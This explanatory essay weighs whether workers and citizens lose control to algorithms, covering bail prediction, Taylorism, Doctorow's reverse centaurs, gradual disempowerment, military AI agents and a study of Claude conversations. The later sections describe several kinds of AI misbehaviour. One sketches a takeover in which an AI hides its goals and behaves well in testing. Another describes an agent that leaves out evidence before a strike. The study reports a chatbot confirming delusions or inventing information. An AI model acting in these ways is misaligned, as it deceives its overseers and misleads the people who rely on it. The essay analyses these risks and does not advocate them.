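The best-known policy case concerns judges in New York City, who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated a policy that followed its ranking. In the simulation, the policy could either cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to weigh.

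These estimates had to account for the selective-labels problem. Court records show what released defendants did, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might jail a defendant for a courtroom remark that was never recorded in his file. The algorithm would rate him by how released defendants with similar files behaved, and might wrongly classify him as safe.

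Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and 14 miss court. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, so they don't have to guess what jailed defendants would have done. They then treat as jailed the 10 the algorithm rates riskiest. If eight of those 10 missed court, 10 absentees remain among the 80 still free. The algorithm matches the strict judge's release rate with four fewer absentees.

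That comparison works only for policies that jail more people than lenient judges do. Cutting jailing by 41.9% would mean releasing many people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers could only estimate how those people would behave. The larger figures are therefore less certain than the finding that judges ranked risk badly. They also come from a simulation, and real judges who see a score may not follow it.

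A second difficulty was that judges may care about more than one kind of risk. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These results make it hard to see what unstated aim would justify the judges' rankings, though a judge might also consider something like a defendant's sick child, which crime figures don't reflect.

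An algorithm in actual use may be worse than one in a study. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* discusses an experiment in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 people recruited online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend. Their predictions were 62% accurate on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts consult. But the participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and in a follow-up experiment without this feedback the algorithms outperformed people by a wider margin.

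### Open-ended work

Burgess's formula could only sort prisoners into groups, but by 2025 AI systems were doing some of the open-ended work that Meehl had reserved for clinicians. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which 21 doctors averaged 20%. The cases were exceptionally difficult, and the doctors were generalists who were not allowed to look anything up or ask a colleague. The result therefore has little bearing on routine appointments and is more relevant to a patient with a baffling illness and no specialist nearby.

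OpenAI's GDPval test covered 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had done the work. They rated the best 2025 model as equal to or better than the human professional on just under half of the tasks, and models have improved considerably since then. Even so, a success rate across 44 occupations is a poor guide to when to defer to a model, because a lawyer needs the rate for contracts like the one under review. Burgess could look up how men with a given score had behaved, but an employer with a one-off report from an AI agent often has no comparable past reports to consult.

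### Choosing an adviser

Patients usually cannot follow the reasoning behind a prescription, but they don't feel that they have lost control of their lives by taking it. They chose to seek help, had some grounds for trusting the doctor, and cared more about getting well than about working out the dose themselves. Choosing a reliable adviser is itself a judgement made for reasons, so it is an exercise of agency.

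The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a general form of this idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that a person or institution normally has legitimate authority over someone who would do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding alone. Raz was writing about people and governments, but the test applies easily to algorithms. He also held that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. This exception would probably cover choosing a spouse but not setting the dose of a blood thinner.

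People can also let a formula combine the ratings of their options while still deciding for themselves what matters. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullet the police should use. The police wanted one that would stop an attacker, civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause, and both sides argued about particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to achieve, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those aims, and added up the ratings with equal weights. The bullet with the highest total stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury. The city council accepted it.

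The comparison with a doctor is imperfect, because the patient chose the doctor, while neither the Polish clerk nor the job seeker chose the profiling formula. When a ministry chooses the adviser, the ministry is the one exercising agency. For such cases, Dawes argues from duty instead. Officials have discretion for the benefit of the people they serve, so an official who insists on a less accurate personal judgement is "cheating the people we serve". This is the better defence of deference at work, and it does not require the clerk to be free, but somebody does have to check that the formula is more accurate in that office and for those people.

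That check has to continue, even for a formula that had a good record ten years ago, because statistical rules become less accurate as the population changes. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades.

### Extending expert work

Experts who follow algorithms give up some judgement, but other workers may gain some. Autor (2024), a labour economist, argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI can help people with less elite training make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid professionals. He thinks earlier computers did the opposite. They made information easier to get, which made the professionals who interpreted it more valuable, and they replaced many middle-class clerks and production workers.

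Autor's model is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a further degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped, but the main causes were new training, a system of certification, and changes to the law. The doctors' lobby fought hard against the legal changes, which nurses needed in order to prescribe.

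The argument depends on workers having a foundation of skill. Autor suggests that an experienced medical worker might use AI to fit an unfamiliar type of catheter, but that somebody with medical judgement must be there in case the procedure goes wrong. In an early study, customer service staff who received AI suggestions reached in three months a standard that normally took ten. This is a real gain for beginners, but the study doesn't show what they could do when a suggestion was bad.

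The same software could therefore help one person do more and take over another person's work. A suggested diagnosis gives a nurse more authority only if she can question it, and if she must accept it, she has just gained a task. Autor says the essay describes what is attainable and is not a forecast. He also gives a counterexample, in which navigation apps made London taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets economically unnecessary. That outcome becomes more likely as AI can do more of a job without a trained person, because employers will have less reason to pay for the training.

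### Accurate about the wrong thing

An algorithm can predict its target accurately and still be a bad guide if the target is a poor measure of what people want. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found this problem in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

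Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the fault, so a nurse who deferred to it because of its excellent record would have been deferring on the wrong question. Training an algorithm to predict past human decisions is equally risky. In a model from Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), such an algorithm can remove the bias in those decisions only if they were noisy enough. An inconsistent recruiter occasionally hires people whom prejudice would usually exclude, and the algorithm can learn from their success. If the recruiter always follows the prejudice, the algorithm will copy it or make it worse.

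Defenders of deference can reply that the hospital algorithm could be fixed. Because it had scored everybody by the same rule, Obermeyer and colleagues could compare its scores with patients' health records, and they showed that giving it a different target to predict greatly reduced the bias. If a thousand doctors had each slightly underestimated Black patients' needs, the bias would have been harder to detect and much harder to correct. The reply is sound, but it depends on outsiders having access to the data. People must also still choose the target, and predictive accuracy is no guide to whether it should be cost, need or the chance of recovery.

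### Reasons a person can contest

Suppose a court's algorithm predicts the right outcome and is more accurate than any judge. A defendant it rates as high risk may still want to know why and have a chance to respond. Danaher's objection to opaque public decisions applies here, and the algorithm's success rate doesn't answer it, because that rate is the same for every defendant and doesn't explain any one rating. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables that its maker does not disclose. A defendant can hardly dispute an entry without knowing that it affects the rating.

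Human judges do not always do better than algorithms. Meehl defined clinical judgement as judgement that the expert cannot fully spell out, so the reasons in a written decision may not be the ones that produced it. Dawes describes a young woman who complained that a university had rejected her on "mere numbers" without an interview. He argues that her grades recorded more than three years of work, and that half an hour of conversation would have told the university little more. He adds that making an exception for one applicant's special talent takes a place from someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked for.

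The best reply to the demand for reasons is that Dawes's formulas are simple. If three facts with equal weights predict as well as a committee, an agency can publish the facts and the weights, and anyone can redo the sum. An applicant could then show that a grade was wrong, or argue in public that college selectivity should not count. *Psychological AI* recommends similarly simple bail tools, which select a few variables and round their weights. In predicting reoffending, an undisclosed tool did only slightly better than strangers on the internet, so secrecy seems to add very little accuracy there.

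A published formula still cannot account for facts it doesn't list, such as the broken leg. Someone in that position needs a person who will hear them and can change the result, so even a firm believer in deferring to algorithms has reason to keep an appeal. Simple formulas also cannot read a scan or draft a contract, and for that work the choice may be between an accurate system that no one can fully explain and a less accurate person. A patient might reasonably choose the accurate system, but a defendant facing jail has a stronger claim to an explanation, as Danaher says of anyone the state coerces.

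## The case that employers and governments are in control, not machines

When an app sets a delivery driver's pace, a company has chosen the app and the quota, and it takes the profit. Some writers therefore describe the driver as subordinate to the company. They think "subordinate to algorithms" misdescribes a relationship between people and leads critics to attack software when they should be trying to change who controls it.

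### Planning the work and doing it

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman made this argument about factory machinery. He was a Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith and in steel plants before becoming a publisher. He began by arguing that an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a certain number of hours, not a fixed amount of work, so the employer's return depends on who controls the pace and method.

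In the 1880s workers controlled both how their work was planned and how it was done, according to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". As a foreman at a steel company, Taylor reckoned that the men under him knew ten times as much about the work as he did. He wanted managers to collect this knowledge and turn it into rules, move all the planning to an office, and tell each worker what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take. Harry Braverman calls this removal of planning from the shop floor the separation of conception from execution.

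Taylor applied the method to skilled machinists. Cutting metal on a lathe involved 12 variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and he spent 26 years running at least 30,000 tests on them. He turned the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, and machinists had to follow them. The slide rule did much of what a recommendation system does now, but the machinists were still subordinate to their employer.

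Taylor's most famous case shows that a worker can lose all discretion over the pace of a job without any machine. A labourer he called Schmidt loaded iron onto railway wagons, lifting and resting when a supervisor with a watch told him to. Schmidt went from 12½ tons a day to 47½, and his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. These figures come from Taylor, who was promoting the method.

Machinery made the separation harder to undo. A foreman had to make machinists obey Taylor's instruction cards, which was awkward because many of them were his friends. From the 1950s, numerical control put the instructions on a punched tape that guided the machine tool directly, so the work no longer depended on the operator obeying them. A machinist already knew what the programming required and could have prepared the tape as well as run the machine. But companies almost always divided the job among a programmer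 at a desk, a tape puncher paid little more than half a machinist's wage, and an operator. One company told a University of Michigan survey that training a machinist by the old methods cost about 12 times as much as training the new kind of operator.

So the technology allowed at least two arrangements, and employers chose the cheaper one. Braverman calls blaming the machine "the reification of a social relation", which means treating an arrangement among people as if it were a property of a thing.

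Critics accuse Braverman of exaggerating the loss of skill and neglecting the new skills that machines require. His best evidence was a Harvard study of 13 automated production systems by James Bright, who found that jobs needed more skill in the early stages of mechanisation and less once machines began to regulate themselves. Bright's finding concerns what jobs require, so it doesn't show that workers lost skills they already had. Others accuse Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, though Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he answered this charge in his introduction. A more damaging criticism is that he paid too little attention to workers' resistance, because if workers can resist, the result depends on their strength as well as on what owners want.

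### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow applies a similar argument to AI. In his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, he calls for tools that work for people and not the other way round. He defines a centaur as a person whom a machine assists, like a human head on a strong animal body. A reverse centaur is a person whom somebody has "conscripted into acting as an assistant to a machine." Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes this definition and repeats the book's main contrast, between two drivers. Doctorow likes his car's lane-departure warning, which he can turn off. An Amazon van driver must sign into at least nine apps and has no choice about the AI tools that continuously score the driving.

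Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, uses the distinction to explain why some people love AI tools and others hate them. He compares two freelance writers. The first had his name on almost all of a 64-page summer supplement, including a reading list full of books a chatbot had invented. A journalist who once compiled similar lists had worked with two other interns, an experienced supervisor and a fact-checking department. The second writer was Doctorow himself, who used AI to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts to find a quotation, then checked it against the recording.

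The comparison is imperfect. Doctorow admits he doesn't know whether the first writer's boss required him to use AI, and infers from the workload that the writer had no choice. The tasks also differed, because anyone can check one quotation in a minute, but checking a list of books takes far longer.

Doctorow gives a better-matched example in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, a speech he posted on his blog, Pluralistic. A hospital could use AI as a second opinion, so that a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day looks again whenever the software disagrees and gets through only 98. Or it could dismiss nine-tenths of its radiologists and have the rest approve the software's diagnoses. A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. One who has to approve the 1,000 that ten used to read has 29 seconds for each. The software could be identical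 in both cases. Doctorow says that the real job of the radiologists who approve the diagnoses is to take the blame. He borrows the writer Dan Davies's term for this, "accountability sink", which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

The hospitals are hypothetical, so they can't support Doctorow's claim that companies create and fund these tools for the express purpose of making reverse centaurs. But the example does isolate the employer's decision. It also explains why he advises critics to switch "from fighting technologies to fighting bosses," a line from the book that Pennisi (2026) quotes in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*.

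### Technology as a choice

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use the history of wages to argue that new technology can enrich a small elite or spread prosperity widely, depending on the choices people make about it. Wealth from better farming in medieval Europe paid for cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation, and working people's incomes stayed flat during the first hundred years of industrialisation in England.

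Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute the belief in a "productivity bandwagon", in which new technology raises output per worker, firms compete to hire more workers, and wages rise. In lecture slides on the site of UNU-WIDER, a UN research institute, Acemoglu explains how automation can break this sequence. Suppose ten workers make 100 chairs a day, and a machine takes over the work of six. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 25 for the four remaining workers, but the firm has no reason to hire anyone. Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress* summarises Acemoglu's conditions for shared prosperity as technology that makes workers more productive and institutions that support them.

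Gans explains in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that prices and regulations influence the direction of technology, but that the people in charge still have considerable discretion over whether to save on labour or make their existing workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that these choices were different where labour had more power. Gans, an economist who has made a similar case, calls their argument controversial.

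Braverman expected employers to keep separating planning from execution for as long as they owned the machines. Acemoglu and Johnson are more hopeful, and think that people can redirect technology within a market economy. But their evidence is mostly about income, and higher pay does not guarantee more discretion, as with Schmidt, whose pay rose 60% while he lost control of when he sat down.

### What bargaining power should change

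If these writers are right, the same software should leave workers freer where they have bargaining power, ownership or legal rights than where they have none of these. In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), an essay on Amazon's warehouses, Doctorow wrote, "The problem here isn't automation, it's power." He thought a union would determine which kind of centaur a worker became.

Suppose a company installs the same scheduling system in two warehouses, but only the first has a union contract that caps the pace and lets staff refuse a task without penalty. If employers and governments are in control rather than the software, workers in the first warehouse should lose less discretion than those in the second. This test would miss part of the effect if Acemoglu and Johnson are right that powerful workers also influence which software a company buys, because both warehouses use the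 same software. Comparing countries would include that influence, but other differences between the countries could also explain the result.

Doctorow's book does not compare countries. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* (2026), a review of the book, calls this a missed opportunity, since he could have looked at Germany's works councils, Nordic bargaining across whole industries, or India's Self-Employed Women's Association. Field studies of managed workers and a German experiment on consulting staff offer more direct evidence. Evidence from the Polish job centres supports only half of the prediction. Clerks in different offices treated the same score differently, so the software did not determine how much discretion they had. But they all worked under the same national scheme, and nothing suggests that unions were stronger in the offices where clerks had more discretion.

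Doctorow's *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs* (Pluralistic, 2022) collects some smaller cases from delivery apps. DoorDash's app hid the full payment for a delivery until the driver had finished it. An outside app called Para showed drivers the total beforehand, so they could refuse jobs that would lose them money. Other drivers agreed online to decline every job below a set payment, expecting the algorithm to raise its offer until somebody accepted. In Indonesia, drivers used modified apps that faked their location to book passengers at railway stations without first sitting in the traffic outside.

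These drivers used information, allies or a technical trick to gain some control over an algorithm that they neither owned nor had a legal right to change. That fits the general idea that power matters, but counting these resources as power makes the prediction harder to refute, because almost any success can then be explained by some form of power. The cases also don't show how much the drivers' earnings rose or how long the tricks worked before a company blocked them.

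A deeper difficulty is that software can weaken workers' bargaining power. An employer who needs four years to train a machinist has more to fear from a strike than one who can train an operator in four months. Doctorow avoids this problem by insisting that AI cannot do the jobs bosses buy it to do. This is increasingly untrue of programming, where AI agents complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours. His claim that bosses choose how to use AI doesn't depend on AI being unable to do those jobs, but his faith in unions partly does, because a strike works best when the employer cannot do without the strikers. Legal rights and ownership are less vulnerable, because a worker keeps a legal right to a review or a share in the company even when the software improves.

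### Managers who take orders too

The boss may have little control either. Many Amazon drivers work for small contractors, which must buy Amazon's vans and have Amazon maintain them. According to Pluralistic, Amazon can drop a contractor without notice and leave it with the leases and the wage bill. Braverman also noticed that lower supervisors in Taylor's factories often carried out the office's plans "more or less blindly", like everyone else. In the OECD's survey, managers had trouble following the logic of the algorithmic tools they used.

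One reply is to follow the chain of control up to whoever can change the terms. For the van driver, that is Amazon. The contractor's weakness supports this argument, since it shows one company controlling another through software and contracts.

The reply is weaker when control is divided. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software from a vendor and cannot modify it. The hospital can blame the vendor for the recommendations, and the vendor can blame the hospital for the workload. A doctors' union could negotiate the workload, but changing the recommendations would take a clause in the purchase contract or a law that binds the vendor. Weizenbaum's military systems, which nobody understood as a whole, are an even harder case for the reply. Somebody could presumably have switched them off, but if nobody could correct them, that was only a crude form of control.

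### Owners under competition

Competition can leave even an owner with little choice. Braverman accepted that national and international competition forces companies that lag behind to pursue productivity. Competition also eroded Taylor's bonuses for workers. Employers cut them as soon as the labour market allowed, and rival firms pushed their workers to the same pace, so the men ended up working much harder for little more than the usual wage. Gans reports that businesses today likewise defend automation as necessary to stay competitive.

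Suppose two delivery firms each pay a driver $200 a day. One sets a quota of 160 parcels, so it pays $1.25 in wages per parcel. The other uses software to enforce a quota of 200, so it pays $1.00 per parcel. If customers choose the cheaper firm, the first firm's owner has to raise the quota or lose customers, however much they care about the drivers.

Now suppose a law limits both firms to 160 parcels. Both pay $1.25 a parcel, neither can undercut the other by speeding up its drivers, and customers pay up to 25 cents more. The market forced the first owner to raise the pace only because the rules allowed it, and people can change the rules. Sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers, follows the same logic. The speech on Pluralistic credits it for the success of the Hollywood writers' strike and calls for its return in the United States,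 where a law of the late 1940s took it away from most workers.

A law can also change what is profitable without setting a quota. The US Copyright Office refuses to register AI-generated works, so anyone may copy them. A film studio that wants exclusive rights therefore has to pay people to do creative work.

The reply is sound, but it leaves a much weaker claim than that employers and governments are in control now. Parcels must be delivered where the customer lives, so a national law covers every competitor, but a software company may have rivals in countries that its own government cannot regulate. Governments that fear losing business to those countries may then hesitate to act. People would be in control only in the sense that they could take control if enough of them acted together, and competition could still gradually take control away from everybody. Doctorow dismisses larger fears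 about AI as free advertising for the companies that sell it. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* (2026) challenges this cynicism from within the safety movement. The challenge is fair, because bosses' control of today's systems is no evidence that anybody will be able to control later ones.

### The same facts, a different cause

Braverman and Doctorow accept much of what the absorption argument describes. Taylor's first step was to encode the experts' knowledge, his office set quotas based on it, and Doctorow's radiologist takes the blame. The two sides disagree about why this happens. Bainbridge holds that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, whoever owns it, while Doctorow thinks the trouble starts when somebody else decides how the worker must use the machine.

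A self-employed radiologist who picks her own software, works at her own pace and can turn the software off would show which effects come from the software rather than from an employer. Doctorow would call her a centaur, meaning a person assisted by a machine. He grants that such people may choose badly, "but those choices are theirs". Bainbridge's argument implies that her attention and skill could fade anyway.

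Time pressure and loss of practice therefore need different remedies. A union contract that guaranteed five minutes per X-ray would give the radiologist who has 29 seconds enough time, but it would not keep her in practice. Regular sessions of reading X-rays without the software might do that, but she would still have only 29 seconds for each one in her normal work.

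## The case that small delegations add up to a loss of human control

When two rival delivery firms have to match each other's quotas, neither owner really sets the pace of work. Some researchers think years of similar pressure on companies, media, ministries and armies could make humanity lose control of society as a whole. They call this gradual disempowerment. It could happen without any AI system rebelling or anybody planning it.

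### A slow route to catastrophe

The idea belongs to the study of existential risk, which covers threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Researchers in this field have mostly worried about people misusing AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, and about a takeover by AI systems with their own goals. In a typical takeover story, a system hides its goals, behaves well in testing, and acts suddenly once nobody can stop it.

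Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control without any of that. Others had described similar risks earlier. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2019 that machine learning could cause a slow catastrophe by making people much better at getting whatever they can measure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later described how many lesser harms could weaken a society until one more shock made it collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk with no single culprit and no defining event.

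Much AI safety research aims at alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their developers and users want. Alignment would remove most of the danger of a takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because an obedient system can still replace people whose influence depended on their participation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls this the "Phase 2" problem. After making AI safe in Phase 1, people have to stay in charge of a world where it outcompetes them at almost everything. The whole process could still be fairly quick, since one summary that Mowshowitz discusses puts it at five to ten years.

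Eisikovits thinks that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the quieter loss of human judgement. Kulveit and colleagues think that a quiet loss could itself lead to catastrophe.

### Why institutions have served people so far

The argument starts with the claim that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing about markets or governments guarantees this. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people also do this without trying, because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought.

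For example, someone in a rich country can rely on being able to buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned money by being useful to somebody else. None of these workers has to care about the buyer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so people provide most of the economy's supply and most of its demand.

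Governments depend on people too. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they needed taxes, workers and soldiers. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator relies on secret police who might refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it. Rentier states are the nearest thing to a test. They live on oil or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say. Norway doesn't fit this pattern, since it has plenty of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians for nearly everything else. Norway's case suggests that good institutions can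 survive when a state stops depending on its citizens in one way. That is encouraging, but we can't infer from it what would happen if a state stopped depending on them altogether.

### When institutions stop needing people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the harder work to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. If AI can also work out which sum to do, displaced workers may not have harder work to move to.

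Each replacement would make sense to the person who ordered it. A firm whose managers check every purchase is slower than one whose software buys on its own. A company can copy software overnight and pays no social security contributions for it, whereas an expert takes years to train. A student who expects AI to do a certain job in five years has little reason to train for it, so trained people become scarce before the AI is ready, and firms then need the AI more. Rising wages would not prove that people were safe, because in a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

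People could end up richer and still lose influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI raises output to 1,000, of which workers earn 100. They are two-thirds richer, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 10%, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and to most people it would feel like a boom. Suppose AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until everything workers buy costs three times as much. Their 100 units buy what 33 used to, so they are poorer than when they earned 60. This is absolute disempowerment. Dividends or a state income could make up the difference in both cases, so a lot depends on who owns the AI.

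The argument about culture compares harmful ideas to parasites. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems come to write, select and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could thrive without benefiting any human. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. This is slight evidence for the argument, because people still chose to share Sydney out of interest, and developers now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

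Governments could come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages. They could also use surveillance software and autonomous weapons to replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems also interpret and apply the law, there will be fewer officials like the Polish clerks who adjusted a score to suit the person in front of them. Elections could continue while politicians, advised by AI, voted on AI-drafted bills about systems that few of them understood.

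### Why the losses might reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can do harm as easily as good. People usually expect it to act as a restraint, as when a government regulates a market, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

They also argue that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every adult an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on their taxes, which would give a bad government a new hold over them. Similarly, asking the state to control AI propaganda gives officials more power over what voters hear.

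Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument because in many democracies they live partly on state payments and do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working people on whom the state still depends, and who expect pensions of their own. That answer is reasonable, but it means nobody has yet seen the situation they fear, so history can neither confirm nor refute their argument.

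The loss might be irreversible because people would lose the means of reversing it. Strikes would put little pressure on employers who didn't need the strikers. A state with pervasive surveillance could stop a protest before it began, and a country that gave up AI on its own would fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that would represent ordinary people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They think it could even end in human extinction, because people need land and energy that AI systems might use more profitably. They describe how these outcomes could come about but don't estimate how likely they are. They make a much stronger case that people would lose influence than that the loss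 would be permanent.

### Speed and judgement in war

Rival armies, unlike delivery firms in the same country, have no government above them that can hold them to the same limits. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines the effect of this on military targeting. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. One step is data fusion, in which analysts combine drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture. Armed forces have a strong motive to give this work to AI agents, because analysts now have far more data than they can handle and speed helps win battles. In January 2026 an American defence strategy called for agents that could help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Davidovic grants that the extent of such uses is unclear. For instance, there is no public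 evidence that Lattice, a command platform made by Anduril, has an agent built on a language model at its core.

Older software raised an alert under conditions somebody had set in advance, such as an object crossing a line. A commander could instead tell an agent that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent would then choose which sensors to use, which reports to trust, how much certainty was enough, and when to consult a person. An officer may still decide whether to strike, but only after the agent has selected the evidence and done most of the interpretation.

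Davidovic compares this officer to a prosecutor. A policeman tells her that the suspect owns the right type of gun and that somebody resembling him was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. She charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the mistake is explained by what the policeman left out. Davidovic argues that a human judgement counts only if it helps explain why the outcome occurred.

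Commanders have always relied on staff who decided what to show them, but those staff could explain their choices and take responsibility for them. Davidovic objects that this part of the chain would have no effective human judgement in it. She argues that careful testing beforehand would not be enough, because an agent keeps revising its plans and its memory, which leaves the developers' intentions too remote to explain a particular strike. Live monitoring would need another AI system to keep up, and people would then be judging the monitor instead of the target. She regards a ban as unrealistic. She recommends no longer treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can have no effect, and working on testing and on guardrails that are not left to a language model to interpret.

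The argument is weaker when officers have time to look at what the agent left out, but competition also affects how much time they have. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 15 minutes. If analysts need 40 minutes to locate it, it will have moved before they find it. An agent that locates it in four minutes leaves 11 for a person to check the evidence, so automation at first makes human review possible. If the enemy then uses its own agents to move the launcher every five minutes, only one minute is left for the check, and an army that still took 11 would miss the launcher.

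### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Most of the argument so far concerns the future. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for present-day signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

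The study defined a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Deferring to an adviser or losing a skill like navigating by the stars does not count by itself. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

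| What the chat could distort | What counted as severe | Severe potential, share of chats | Signs of actual distortion, share of chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

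The rate for beliefs comes to about 1,140 conversations in the sample, and the same rate would give 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't often go back to tell the chatbot. Some did go back after sending romantic or family messages that Claude wrote for them, and said things like "it wasn't me".

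These rates are imprecise because an AI model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. The differences between subjects are more trustworthy because they are large. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when a chat showed that the user had actually made a value judgement or taken an action that was not their own. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

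Mitchell and colleagues fear a loop in which training on approval makes AI systems harder to oversee, and Sharma and colleagues tested one part of it. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 prompts designed to invite dependence. This selection made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So this preference model did not simply reproduce users' tastes, but it did not correct them either.

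Among the rated chats, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. This rise does not establish a trend in society, because people choose which chats to rate, and the people who do so may have changed. As models get better at simple tasks, fewer users complain about failures, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated chats. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The main sample covers a single week, so it cannot show any trend, and both samples come from one company's product.

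The study also measured something different from what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a man who lets Claude write his love letters still earns a wage and has a vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible connection, though their data do not test it. They say that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if those teams' work reflects the AI's values more than the people's, important work would drift away from what people value.

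### Were people ever in control?

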